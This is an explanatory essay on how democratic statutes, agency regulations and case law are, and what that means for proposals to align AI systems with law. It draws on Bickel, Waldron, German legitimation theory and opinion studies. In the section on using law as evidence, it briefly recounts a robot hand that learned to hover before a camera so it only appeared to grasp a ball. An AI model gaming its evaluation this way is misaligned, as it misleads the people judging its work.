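# The Democratic Credentials of Case Law and Regulation as Sources of Values for AI

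## Three kinds of law and why AI developers look to them

The democratic credentials of a source of law are the features that give it a claim to represent the people it binds. A legislature's credentials are clear because voters choose its members and can remove them. But judges and government agencies make much of the law that people live under, and nobody elected them to legislate. Lawyers and political theorists have long argued over how much that matters. Their argument now bears on artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers propose that AI systems should take their values, or at least the limits on their conduct, from law because it comes out of a democratic process. Most of this literature is American, as are most of the examples below.

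### How each kind of law comes to bind

A statute is a law that an elected legislature enacts. In the U.S. Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate must pass a bill in the same words, and the president normally signs it, though two-thirds of each chamber can enact it over a veto. State legislatures work in a similar way. Many have banned drivers from holding a phone, and a driver who does so in those states breaks the law even if no accident follows.

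A regulation is a binding general rule that an executive body issues under a power granted by statute. In 1970, for example, Congress passed a workplace safety statute and left the detailed standards to the Department of Labor. The department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration now requires employers in factories and warehouses to protect workers from falls of four feet or more. To make a rule like this, an agency usually publishes a draft in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes comments from the public. It then answers the comments and publishes a final text, which binds employers much as a statute would.

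Case law is the law that courts make when they decide disputes. A court's order binds only the parties to the case, but its reasoning also affects later cases, because lower courts must follow higher ones and most courts try to treat like cases alike. For example, if a shopper slips on a wet supermarket floor where the staff had put out no warning, the store will probably have to pay for the injury. In most American states, judges rather than legislatures created that duty, over many lawsuits.

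The supermarket's duty is part of the common law, the rules that courts develop where no statute governs. A legislature that dislikes a common-law rule can replace it with an ordinary statute. American states did this in the early twentieth century, when workers' compensation schemes replaced most lawsuits by injured employees against their employers.

Courts also make law when they interpret statutes. In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an employer's disability plan could exclude pregnancy without breaching the statutory ban on sex discrimination at work. Congress disagreed and amended the statute in 1978.

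Constitutional rulings are much harder to change. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the Supreme Court required police to warn suspects in custody of their right to silence before questioning them. Congress passed a statute in 1968 to restore the older, looser test, but in *Dickerson v. United States* (2000) the Court refused to give the statute effect because the *Miranda* rule rested on the Constitution. Legislators who object to such a ruling can seek a constitutional amendment, which needs the support of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, or wait for the Court to change its mind. British courts, by contrast, cannot strike down an act of Parliament. Case law therefore varies widely in how easily an elected majority can undo it.

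When these kinds of law conflict, the constitution prevails over a statute, and a statute prevails over a regulation or the common law. A regulation that goes beyond the power Congress granted has no force, and Congress can cancel even a valid one by passing a law. A court's interpretation of a statute ranks equally with the statute, and its interpretation of the constitution ranks equally with the constitution.

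Two things complicate this order. Federal law outranks state law, so a valid federal agency rule can displace a statute that an elected state legislature passed. A legislature also depends on courts to uphold its authority over agencies and the common law, because judges decide whether a conflict exists by settling what the statute means and whether the agency went beyond it.

### How much of each there is

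Congress enacts only a small share of federal laws and regulations. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,441 regulations from federal agencies in 2025 and 68 laws from Congress, a ratio of about 36 to one. The count is unofficial and comes from a university research centre. The ratio is also uncertain, because the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns for less regulation, has published an index titled "18 rules for every law", which must count more laws or cover a different period.

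Both sources show that 2025 was a low year for new rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The week in regulations* gives 3,168 final rules for 2022, 3,018 for 2023 and 3,248 for 2024, and describes the 2025 total as the lowest since the 1970s. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration's First Year with RegStats* (2026) records a historic peak in Federal Register pages in 2024 and a sharp fall the year after. Dobkin and colleagues report that the new administration had ordered agencies to eliminate ten regulations for every one they issued.

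Raw counts also give equal weight to rules and statutes of very different importance. Ballotpedia's *An overview of the rules, agency documents, and notices* counts 110 "significant" final rules issued by the Trump administration in 2025, which is still more than the 68 statutes. A 1993 executive order reserves "significant" mainly for rules that could have large effects on the economy, the environment, public health, or state and local governments, so most of the 2,441 rules were small matters. A statute can run to hundreds of pages and remake the tax code, though several of the 68 only cancelled a regulation.

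The volume of case law cannot be compared directly with that of statutes and regulations. The U.S. Supreme Court decides around sixty argued cases a year. The federal courts of appeals resolve tens of thousands, most of them in opinions that do not bind later courts, and state courts develop most of the common law. Legislatures have therefore written only part of what a researcher would need to train an AI system on "the law".

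### Legal alignment

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to act as people want it to. Developers need technical methods that reliably produce the behaviour they specify, but someone also has to decide what to specify. At present, AI companies mostly decide this themselves, in documents that set out how their models should behave.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey an alternative called legal alignment, which they define as the field that tries to design AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. They distinguish it from regulating AI companies, which places duties on the people who build and sell the systems. A developer could pursue legal alignment without any new law. The field is young but active. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026)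 record an August 2025 meeting of more than forty scholars, who did not all agree.

Developers already draw on law to some extent. Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's published specification for its models requires compliance with applicable law. Anthropic's first "constitution" for its Claude models, a list of principles used in training, drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, a mix that suggests the choice of sources has been improvised.

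The case for law starts from the weaknesses of the alternatives. A system that does whatever its user intends will help a user who intends a crime, while one that follows its developer's values invites the complaint that a few companies are imposing their opinions on everyone else. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) give the example of Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 produced racially diverse pictures of "1943 German soldiers" and refused to depict a white couple while depicting couples of other races. Critics took this as evidence that the staff's politics had influenced the product. O'Keefe and colleagues want a constraint beyond the user's wishes that the developer did not invent. They concede that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect, but hold that in a republic the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values.

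Nay (2023) had made a similar claim about law as data in *Law Informs Code*. He grants that law partly reflects who held power when it was made, but considers it the most legitimate record of a society's values available. He argues that lawmaking is an authoritative procedure for combining what different people want into one answer. Researchers have also proposed training AI on opinion surveys, people's judgements of moral dilemmas, or the developers' own beliefs, but Nay argues that none of these comes with such a procedure.

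Kolt and colleagues also see public legitimacy as law's main advantage, but they call legal alignment only a "lower bound". Law does not address much of what matters morally, and some laws are so unjust that a well-designed system should not carry them out.

### Three uses of law in an AI system

AI developers can use law as a limit on a system's conduct, as evidence of what the public values, or as a set of worked examples. A single project may use law in all three ways, but some of these uses depend more than others on the law's democratic origin.

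As a limit, law rules out certain actions by an AI system. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks as a human expert would, to work loyally for the person who deploys them but refuse illegal actions on that person's behalf. The law does not currently impose duties on software, so they propose that it should. Kolt and colleagues describe another approach, asking what the law would require of a human in the same position. An agent building a website would then check a photograph's licence before copying it. California and New York have enacted statutes on advanced AI that use a version of this test, referring to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

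A rule that is in force limits what an AI system may do, regardless of where the rule came from. An AI system that plans a warehouse would have to include the guardrail at four feet, as a human architect would, although no member of Congress ever voted on the height. The duty to comply applies even if someone questions whether an agency ought to have the power to set such a rule.

Using law as evidence is more ambitious. Developers train many systems by scoring their behaviour, but nobody can score every action in every situation, and the gaps cause problems. Nay recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball while a human judged its success through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Law might help fill such gaps with information about what people actually want. For example, a ban on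 using phones while driving shows how a community weighs convenience against danger on the road, and a system could apply that weighting to a situation that no rule covers.

Inferring public attitudes from a law works only if the people who made it were tracking public opinion. Nay, drawing on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, argues that legislators do so because they lose their seats if they misjudge opinion too badly. McAdams gives the example of a ban on employment discrimination against LGBT workers, from which an observer could infer widespread disapproval of such discrimination. Some state legislatures did pass such bans, but the nationwide ban came from the Supreme Court's interpretation of a 1964 statute in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). Polls may well show that the public agreed with the result, but electoral pressure did not produce it. An AI system that treated the ban as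 evidence of voters' attitudes in 1964 would be badly wrong.

Worked examples are useful because rules are vaguer than they look. Nay cites a study by Lisa Shay and colleagues in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce ordinary speed limits. Run on the same driving data, the programs differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued. An instruction such as "respect privacy" leaves far more open to interpretation than a speed limit does. Kolt and colleagues imagine a user asking a system with that instruction to unmask anonymous social media accounts from public information. They suggest that a legally aligned system would consider how similar cases were decided and what the instruction was meant to achieve. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws the same parallel between law and AI alignment. It compares methods that instil general principles with methods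 that define through example, and finds promise and difficulty in both.

Judges supply most of this material, and a developer may want their technique more than their authority. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses the common law of agency, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, only to analyse AI agents, and does not examine how that law applies to them. An analytic tool doesn't need voters' approval. But a system that learns what counts as "reasonable care" from negligence cases learns what judges have thought reasonable as well as how they reason, so it matters who chose the judges.

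Advocates of legal alignment tend to speak of law as one thing. O'Keefe and colleagues list the Constitution, statutes, regulations and case law together as its authoritative sources. But when they explain why law is legitimate, they rely chiefly on the way a bill becomes a statute, which requires broad agreement among the people's elected representatives. They take this point from Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), where he used it to object that Congress had handed too much of its lawmaking power to the executive. Gorsuch was therefore arguing against treating statutes and executive rules alike. This leaves open whether the claim that law is the most legitimate record of a society's values holds for law that no legislature wrote.

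## What it means for a source of law to be democratic

Political theorists and constitutional lawyers apply the word "democratic" to more than lawmaking by elected legislatures, so judges and agencies are not ruled out by definition. They disagree about how democratic judges and agencies are, partly because they have different features of democracy in mind. Five of those features matter most when comparing kinds of law. It helps to treat them as separate tests because the same law often passes some and fails others.

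### Five tests

A law passes the authorization test if an elected body gave its maker the power to make it. The federal rule on falls in warehouses passes because a statute authorized it. The supermarket's duty to warn about wet floors meets the test less fully, because state constitutions and legislatures set up the courts, but no legislature asked judges to write rules for shop floors.

Accountability means that voters can remove the lawmaker or the lawmaker's superior. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Labor at any time, and voters can replace the president. Federal judges are properly authorized, because an elected president nominates them and an elected Senate confirms them. But they serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, so they are not accountable in this sense.

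The reversibility test is whether an elected body can undo the result. Voters could not remove the justices who decided *General Electric v. Gilbert*, the pregnancy case, but Congress undid their ruling within two years. The *Miranda* warnings nearly fail the test because they rest on the Constitution, so an ordinary statute cannot undo them. Reversibility is a matter of degree, and even an ordinary statute needs a majority with the time and will to pass it.

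Participation and reasons form a single test, which a source of law meets if the people it binds can be heard before the law takes effect and the lawmaker answers them. Statutes can do badly on this test because Congress may pass a thousand-page bill hours after its leaders release the text, without having to explain the choices in it. An agency that made a rule this way would normally lose in court. Judges hear both sides and usually publish their reasons, but a precedent also affects people who never knew about the case.

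Political equality requires that each citizen count the same. Elections come closest to this when each citizen has one vote and districts have equal populations, and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron bases much of his case for legislatures on political equality. Anyone may comment on a draft regulation, but a trade association can pay lawyers to respond to every draft, while most citizens never hear of one. An agency can therefore let everyone participate and still give some citizens more influence than others. A referendum counts every vote equally, but voters don't have to give reasons for their decision and can't be voted out for it.

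### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists usually discuss these matters as questions of legitimacy. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, separates two meanings of the word. Power is legitimate in the prescriptive sense if people ought to obey it, and in the descriptive sense if they regard it as rightful.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from voters' participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving people's problems. As Engel explains, scholars developed output legitimacy with the European Union in mind. Critics thought the EU's links to voters, which run partly through national governments, were too weak. Defenders replied that the EU could also earn legitimacy through results such as the common market.

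In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Schmidt used the term throughput for what happens between the vote and the result. She judged it by how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the process of governing is. In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU* (2019), she argued that throughput cannot replace input or output but that legitimacy still needs it.

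Participation and reasons are mostly tests of throughput, and the other four are mostly tests of input. None of them measures output, because solving problems does not make a government democratic. A king who ends a famine was still not chosen by his subjects, and they cannot remove him. Similarly, an agency's results may be a good argument for it, but they do not show that it is democratic.

### The chain of legitimation

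German constitutional law has a stricter account of input. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a law professor who became a judge on the Federal Constitutional Court, held that an unbroken chain must link the people to every exercise of public power. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Democracy as a Constitutional Principle*, a summary of his essay, officials must get their power from the people, and ruling in the people's interest is not enough.

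The chain has two strands, personal and substantive legitimation. Personal legitimation concerns who holds office. Voters elect parliament, parliament elects the chancellor, and the government appoints officials or the people who appoint them. Substantive legitimation concerns what officials decide, which must trace back to the people's will through statutes and supervision. Engel notes that German officials need explicit statutory authority to interfere with freedom or property.

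Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff, in Verfassungsblog's *Modernisation in Continuity* (2019), traces the metaphor to a conference remark of 1957 and suspects that lawyers borrowed it from commercial paper. The holder of a bill could claim payment only if an unbroken series of earlier holders had signed it over. Böckenförde used the idea to oppose the 1968 student movement's demand that universities, companies and state agencies each be governed by a vote of their members. He thought this would give groups a power that belonged to the whole people. The court later limited how far public employees could share in running their own agencies. On this view, more participation can make government less democratic if it gives insiders more say than everyone else.

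A chain of appointments is not democratic in itself. Kley, in *Kontexte der Demokratie*, compares it to the way authority is passed down in churches and monarchies. A bishop, for example, can trace his office through a long line of predecessors. A democratic chain has to start with the voters, and they need some way to control the people at the other end, which becomes harder with each extra link.

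The Federal Constitutional Court faced this problem when the EU gave the European Central Bank (ECB) new powers to supervise banks. The same reform barred the German finance ministry from instructing its own bank regulator when the regulator worked within the new system. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 30 July 2019* (2019), the court called such breaks "drops in influence". It accepted them because there were good reasons for independence and because other safeguards partly made up for the loss. These included appointment by elected bodies, reports to parliaments, review by courts, and the power to amend or repeal the underlying law.

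The judges thus assessed democratic legitimation by its overall level, so strength on one test could offset weakness on another. This is more realistic than demanding a perfect chain of legitimation, since few modern governments could do without independent bodies. But it sets no clear threshold, so two judges who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

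### What people respond to

Researchers have tried to measure whether people care more about having a say or about getting what they want. This is hard to tell from real elections, because people who backed the winner tend to get both. Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023), in *Outcomes or participation*, separated the two in a laboratory at Trento University in Italy. Each of their 98 participants could earn 100 units of experimental money by moving sliders on a screen. The instructions called for a 30 percent tax, but participants knew that nobody would check and they could pay nothing. The tax would go to one or more of ten public bodies, including the Red Cross, a local hospital, the army and the tax authority. Participants marked which of the ten they found acceptable.

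One regime chose the recipient at random, and the other three allocated the money based on participants' approvals. Of those three, one gave everything to the most popular body, another split the money among the top three in fixed shares, and the last gave each body a share in proportion to its support. Participants stated how much tax they would pay under each of the four regimes, and what they would give up to avoid the random one.

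Supporting the recipients and having influence over the choice both led participants to pay more tax. Each additional body that a participant found acceptable was associated with about one more unit of tax. Average payments were about 4 of the 30 units under random selection, 8 when the winner took all, and 11 under each of the two sharing regimes. Participants also offered between four and five units to avoid random selection. Most of that came from people who liked the bodies they expected to win. The researchers estimated that someone who liked none of the expected favourites would have offered only about one unit.

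Engel and colleagues conclude that people want a say mainly to steer the money, but that having a say also has a small effect of its own. The evidence for this independent effect is thin. Every participant answered for all four regimes, so controlling for a fixed trait of the participant could not have changed the differences between regimes. Yet the paper cites as support that these differences stayed exactly the same after controlling for whether a participant liked the expected favourites. Better evidence is that the effect of having a say did not depend significantly on how many bodies a participant found acceptable, though the study had fewer people than the 134 planned and could have missed such a link. In a pilot, the default recipient was the popular Red Cross instead of a random body, and its appeal masked the effect of having a say. Engel's later summary of the experiment mentions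 only the wish to steer the money.

In *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*, first published in 2018, Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski also found that output, meaning the results of government, mattered most to people. They asked 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to choose between ways of governing whose input, throughput and output varied at random. The study was partly a test of "stealth democracy", the theory that people ignore procedure as long as government produces good results. Democratic Audit's *Why it’s not just about the outcome* (2018) presents the findings as evidence that citizens care about procedure too.

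People's stated views on legitimacy may not predict their behavior. *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* reports a field study of participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. Taking part durably raised people's view of their government's legitimacy but had no overall effect on whether they paid their taxes. Supporters of the governing party became more willing to pay, while other participants became less willing.

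All of these studies measure legitimacy in the descriptive sense. If most people would accept a good rule from an unelected official, such rules may be easy to enforce, but that acceptance does not change how the official was chosen.

### Binding, right or popular

A law can be legally binding even if it has no democratic credentials. When Chile returned to elected government in 1990, for example, the constitution that the Pinochet dictatorship had introduced a decade earlier remained in force. A democratic decision can also lack legal force. British voters chose to leave the European Union in a 2016 referendum that did not legally oblige Parliament to act.

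Democratic credentials do not make a law right, either. Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the legislatures of almost every state approved the national ban on alcohol, and the country repealed it fourteen years later. Unelected judges sometimes reach a better answer than elected representatives. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down state bans on interracial marriage that few Americans would defend today.

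Most Americans disapproved of interracial marriage when the Court decided *Loving*, but even if the ruling had matched public opinion, that would not have given it democratic credentials. A good poll treats people equally, since a random sample gives everyone the same chance of being asked. However, nobody authorised the pollster to make law, and respondents can favour both lower taxes and higher spending without having to reconcile them. An agency that issues a popular rule has judged public opinion correctly, but that does not give it the public's authority.

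### Three hard cases

When the Federal Reserve, the U.S. central bank, raises interest rates, borrowing becomes more expensive for millions of people. Its authorization is clear, because Congress created it by statute in 1913 and could change its powers the same way. Its accountability is much weaker, because its governors serve fourteen-year terms and the statute lets the president remove them only for cause. Five of the twelve votes on interest rates also belong to heads of regional Federal Reserve banks, whom no elected official appoints.

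The ECB makes the same kind of decision, but its powers are far harder to take back. *Adjudicating economics* points out that doing so would require amending both the EU treaties and the German constitution. Germany wanted this arrangement to protect stable prices from politicians. Because voters and parliaments have so little control over the bank, its democratic legitimacy depends more on the reasons it gives. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020), on government bond purchases, faulted the ECB for neither assessing nor substantiating their proportionality. The court wanted the bank to weigh its monetary aims against effects on savings and house prices, among other things, and held that courts may not simply accept the bank's positions. Defenders of central banks usually appeal to expertise instead, an argument that also matters for ordinary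 agencies.

A jury does best on equality because courts draw jurors at random from the community, although exclusions and lawyers' challenges make the draw less equal. Jury service also has a firm basis in constitutions and statutes. But American jurors normally give no reasons, their service ends with the verdict, so voters have nobody to remove, and no elected body can overturn an acquittal. Weakness on these three tests would be alarming in a lawmaker, but it is easier to accept in a jury because a verdict settles one case and sets no precedent, so few people are affected.

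A malapportioned chamber, one whose members represent very different numbers of people, has the opposite profile. California has nearly seventy times as many people as Wyoming, and each elects two U.S. senators. A statute that passes the Senate does well on authorization and accountability, and the public may have had many chances to comment, but each Californian had much less representation than each Wyomingite. The imbalance also affects reversibility, because the same chamber would have to agree to repeal the statute. The Constitution protects each state's equal vote in the Senate from ordinary amendment.

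Federal systems often accept unequal votes to protect smaller states. Augsberg explains that the German court, in its Lisbon Treaty ruling, tied democracy to "one person, one vote" and found EU institutions incompatible with that principle because those institutions also have to protect minorities among the member states. Someone who puts voting equality first will therefore consider an act of Congress less democratic than a statute from a state legislature with equal districts, even though the act of Congress takes legal precedence.

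## The objection to judges overruling elected legislatures

Judicial review is a court's power to refuse to apply a statute that it decides conflicts with the constitution, as the Supreme Court did in *Dickerson*. Judges who use this power overrule people whom the voters chose and can remove. Alexander Bickel, a Yale law professor, named this problem the "counter-majoritarian difficulty" in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), and American scholars have argued about it ever since. Friedman's *The Birth of an Academic Obsession* (2002) is the fifth part of a history of that argument.

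### Bickel's difficulty

Bickel wrote that a court striking down a law "thwarts the will of representatives of the actual people of the here and now", in a passage that The American Prospect (2005) quotes. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In a democracy, the living majority should settle contested public questions through the representatives it elects.
2. The statutes that an elected legislature passes broadly reflect what that majority wants.
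3. A court that refuses effect to a statute defeats the legislature's choice, and voters cannot remove the judges.
4. The legislature cannot restore its choice by passing another statute.
5. Judicial review therefore runs against democracy, and anyone who defends it must justify the exception.

*Dysfunction, Deference, and Judicial Review* identifies the second premise as the step that turns respect for the people's will into deference to politicians. Bickel knew that American politics was more complicated than simple majority rule, but he thought the complications didn't change the essential point. The famous passage gives less attention to the fourth premise, though the argument needs it, because a ruling that Congress could quickly reverse would hardly thwart anyone.

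Bickel did not want to abolish judicial review. According to an essay on SCOTUSblog, he raised the difficulty to ask what special role Supreme Court justices could play, and answered that they should stand for enduring principles and educate the public about them. Chemerinsky (2012), in *Online Alexander Bickel symposium*, calls the long effort to reconcile judicial review with democracy misguided and impossible.

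### Waldron's argument

Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, went further than Bickel. He argued that no justification for "strong" judicial review, in which a court can prevent a statute from being applied, succeeds in a reasonably healthy democracy. He left aside weaker systems such as the British one, where judges can declare that a statute violates rights but must still apply it.

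Waldron asks readers to imagine a society that meets four conditions. All adults elect its legislature, which works reasonably well. Its courts are independent and also work well, but the judges do not represent anyone. Most people sincerely believe in individual and minority rights. They still disagree, persistently and in good faith, about what those rights require. Two people may both value free speech, for example, but disagree about whether the law should punish racist abuse. A bill of rights won't settle the disagreement, because each can interpret its broad wording to support their own view. The society therefore needs a way to decide, and Waldron compares legislatures and courts on the quality of their decisions and the fairness of their procedures.

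Waldron disagrees with defenders of courts who say that judges make better decisions about rights because they see how a law affects an actual person, work from the text of a bill of rights, and give reasons. He argues that by the time a case reaches a supreme court, the person has mostly disappeared from view, and an advocacy group may have picked the plaintiff to suit its argument. He also argues that the text draws judges into disputes about wording, and that their reasons often concern their authority to decide rather than the moral question.

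Waldron's main example is abortion. The British House of Commons' 1966 debate on a bill to liberalize the law fills about a hundred pages of the official record, and opponents of the bill praised how respectfully others had listened to them. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973) runs to about fifty pages, but Waldron finds only a few paragraphs in it on the moral issues. The comparison shows that a legislature can reason well about rights, but not that legislatures usually do. Waldron chose a debate that he admired, and party leaders had let members vote as they wished, which is rare.

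He only needs to show that the two sides are even on this point, however, because he thinks the argument from process is one-sided in favor of legislatures. Suppose a citizen loses on an issue of rights and asks why these particular people should decide it for her. A legislator can answer that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing them. If she then asks why her side's views did not get more weight, the legislator can answer that majority voting gives every view equal weight, first among citizens and then among their representatives.

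Supreme Court justices have a much weaker democratic claim to decide than legislators do. Elected politicians chose them, but Waldron calls this "staggeringly inadequate" compared with regular elections. The justices also decide by majority vote, so five can outvote four. Legislators can justify having equal votes because they represent equal citizens, but the justices represent nobody.

A defender of judicial review could say that majority voting makes a court more accurate. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century that if each voter is independently right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and larger groups do better. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of nine is right about 73 percent of the time, and a majority of 435, the size of the House of Representatives, is almost always right. As Waldron notes,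 this reasoning favours legislatures over courts, if it favours either. It probably proves little about either institution, because legislators follow their parties and justices persuade one another, so their votes are not independent.

Defenders of judicial review usually reply that majorities can tyrannize minorities. Waldron answers that losing a vote is not in itself oppression. A man who votes against abortion rights and loses has lost no right of his own. The danger of tyranny is greatest when the people outvoted are also the people whose rights are at stake, as when white legislators vote for white privilege over the objections of black colleagues. Waldron points out that opinion on abortion and affirmative action does not divide this way, since many women and many African Americans are on each side.

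This is also why Waldron limits his argument to societies that meet the four conditions. If elections are unfair, a legislator can no longer tell the losing citizen that she had an equal say. If most people don't care about a minority's rights, the majority's decision is no longer a good-faith view of what those rights are. Even then, he says, judicial review helps only if judges are less prejudiced than legislators. He leaves open whether the United States meets his conditions. John Hart Ely, a constitutional scholar, based his defence of judicial review on cases where representation fails.

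### Replies to Waldron

Richard Fallon, a Harvard law professor, replied in 2008 that judicial review could be worth having even if courts were no better than legislatures at identifying rights. He compared it to a criminal trial, where the rules favour the defendant because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. If violating a right is likewise worse than protecting it too much, a law that may violate rights should have to satisfy both the legislature and a court. If each missed 30 percent of violations, independently of the other, both would miss only 9 percent.

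The second check also blocks more harmless laws. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether blocking a law can itself violate rights. Waldron argues that it can, citing about 170 labour statutes that American courts struck down between 1880 and 1935, many of them meant to protect workers. Fallon's argument is therefore most persuasive for rights such as freedom from torture, where excessive caution by judges is unlikely to deprive other people of their own rights. It is much less persuasive where each side in a case claims a right.

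*In Defense of Judicial Review* objects to the way Waldron combines his two arguments. It argues that a loss of fairness is not enough to reject judicial review, because better outcomes could outweigh that loss. Waldron accepts that a clear advantage in outcomes would count heavily, so the remaining dispute is whether anyone can demonstrate one. Hutchinson (2009) doubts that anyone can, and criticizes both Waldron and Fallon for assuming that there are reliable grounds for identifying the correct answer about rights. Without such grounds, he argues, claims about good outcomes depend on claims about good process.

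In 2010, Alon Harel and Tsvi Kahana defended judicial review without claiming that it improves outcomes. They argued that a person whose rights a law may have violated is entitled to a hearing, which means a chance to complain, an explanation, and an honest reconsideration of the decision. Voting does not provide this because a legislature need not answer any one citizen, whereas a court must answer anyone who brings a proper case, even if the statute had overwhelming support.

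Harel and Kahana identify something that elections leave out, but it is less clear why the body that holds the hearing should have the last word. A court could hear the complaint, explain its view and send the statute back to the legislature to reconsider. They also defend the claims of the person in court, but a constitutional ruling binds millions of people who had no hearing.

### Whether legislatures speak for majorities

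Bickel's second premise is weakest in the United States, the country he was writing about. The 26 smallest states have less than a fifth of the population but can supply a majority of the Senate. Most bills also need the votes of sixty of the hundred senators to end debate, and the president can then veto them. A proposal with majority support can fail at any of these points. Waldron himself calls the drawing of American electoral districts "disgraceful". Another essay on SCOTUSblog argues that Bickel wildly overestimated how democratic the whole system was, and so had no reason to single out the courts.

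Old statutes are another problem for the premise. The obstacles that stop new bills also stop repeals, so a law can outlast its support. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down an 1879 ban on using contraceptives. The voters who had elected that legislature were dead, so Bickel's phrase "here and now" describes such a law poorly.

The political scientist Mark Graber questioned the premise in a different way in a 1993 article on what he called the "nonmajoritarian difficulty". He argued that courts often step in because elected politicians cannot agree or do not want to be responsible for the answer. Slavery was one of his examples. In 1850 Congress left its status in new western territories unsettled and made it easier to appeal disputes over slaves to the Supreme Court. The Court then held in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) that Congress had no power to ban slavery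 in the territories. The ruling was a moral disaster, but leading politicians had wanted the justices to decide the issue.

Graber's cases show that there is sometimes no clear majority decision for a court to overrule. But the judges are still not accountable in those cases, and when politicians pass a hard question to a court, it is harder for voters to know whom to blame. The Senate's faults also do not make the Court more democratic by comparison, because the same malapportioned Senate confirms the justices, who can then serve for decades after the senators have left.

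### Whether courts defy the public for long

Another response to Bickel is that judges can defeat a majority but rarely do so for long. The political scientist Robert Dahl made the classic case for this in 1957. He examined federal statutes that the Court had struck down soon after Congress passed them, and found that Congress usually got its policy in the end, though sometimes after many years. He attributed this mainly to appointments. Presidents had filled a seat every 22 months on average, so a new national majority could soon choose justices who shared its views. But the timing of appointments is irregular. Jimmy Carter appointed no justices in four years, and Donald Trump appointed three in his first term.

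Friedman gave public pressure a larger role in *The Will of the People* (2009), a history of the Court and public opinion. Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress in 1937 for the power to add up to six justices to the Court, which had struck down major parts of his economic programme. The Court began to uphold similar laws, and the plan failed. Historians still dispute whether the threat caused the change, since one crucial vote came before Roosevelt announced the plan.

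The Court and the public could also come to agree because people get used to its rulings. In *Will Supreme Court opinions provoke public backlash*, Grossmann discusses research by the political scientist Joe Ura, who finds that public opinion moves against the direction of the Court's decisions, but only for a time. If opposition fades while a ruling stands, the Court may end up in line with a majority it once defied.

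The main contrary evidence comes from *A decade-long longitudinal survey* (Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, 2022), which polled national samples of 1,500 to about 2,200 adults in 2010, 2020 and 2021. Respondents said how they would decide the policy question in each of 32 prominent cases and how they expected the Court to rule. In 2020, for example, 83 percent thought it should be illegal to fire someone for being gay, the issue in *Bostock*.

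Because respondents and justices had answered the same questions, the researchers could place both on one scale from liberal to conservative. Their model estimates the probability that person *i* agrees with the Court's decision in case *j* as Φ(βⱼxᵢ − αⱼ). Here xᵢ is the person's ideology, βⱼ is how strongly ideology affects agreement in that case, αⱼ adjusts for the decision's overall popularity, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The average respondent scores zero, and one unit is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely respondents' views vary.

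In 2010 and 2020 the Court's position was close to that of the average American. By April 2021, after Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the Court had moved to 0.73, near the average Republican and to the right of about three-quarters of the public, but respondents placed it at only 0.10. If public pressure keeps the justices in line with public opinion, as Friedman argued, it may work slowly when people don't notice how far the Court has moved.

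This is good evidence of a sudden gap, but it covers only one term after Barrett's appointment, so it cannot show that the gap lasted. The researchers chose cases for their prominence, but dropping any single case from a survey made little difference to the results. A larger limitation for Bickel's question is that respondents gave their views on policy, not law, and many of the rulings did not overturn a statute (*Bostock*, for example, interpreted one).

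Polls differ on how much the public agreed with the Supreme Court's rulings in the term that ended in summer 2026. FiftyPlusOne's *Major Supreme Court decisions this term are underwater with Americans* (2026) reports that in SCOTUSPoll, an academic survey, a majority agreed with the Court in only six of fourteen major cases. The Marquette Law School Poll (2026), which surveyed 1,076 adults in late July, found majorities in favour of eleven of thirteen rulings. SCOTUSPoll was conducted in the spring, before most of the decisions, and Marquette's poll was conducted afterwards. The polls also covered different cases, and FiftyPlusOne warns that question wording matters a great deal when people know little about a case. YouGov (2026) also found that some rulings matched majority opinion and others went against it.

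Only some of the rulings in the Marquette poll raise Bickel's difficulty, because several upheld a statute or restrained the president. At least four limited what elected legislatures had enacted:

| Ruling | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law may not ban guns for a drug user | 61% | 39% |
| A state may not ban conversion therapy | 53% | 47% |
| The president may remove heads of independent agencies | 49% | 51% |
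| Parties may coordinate with candidates' campaigns | 47% | 53% |

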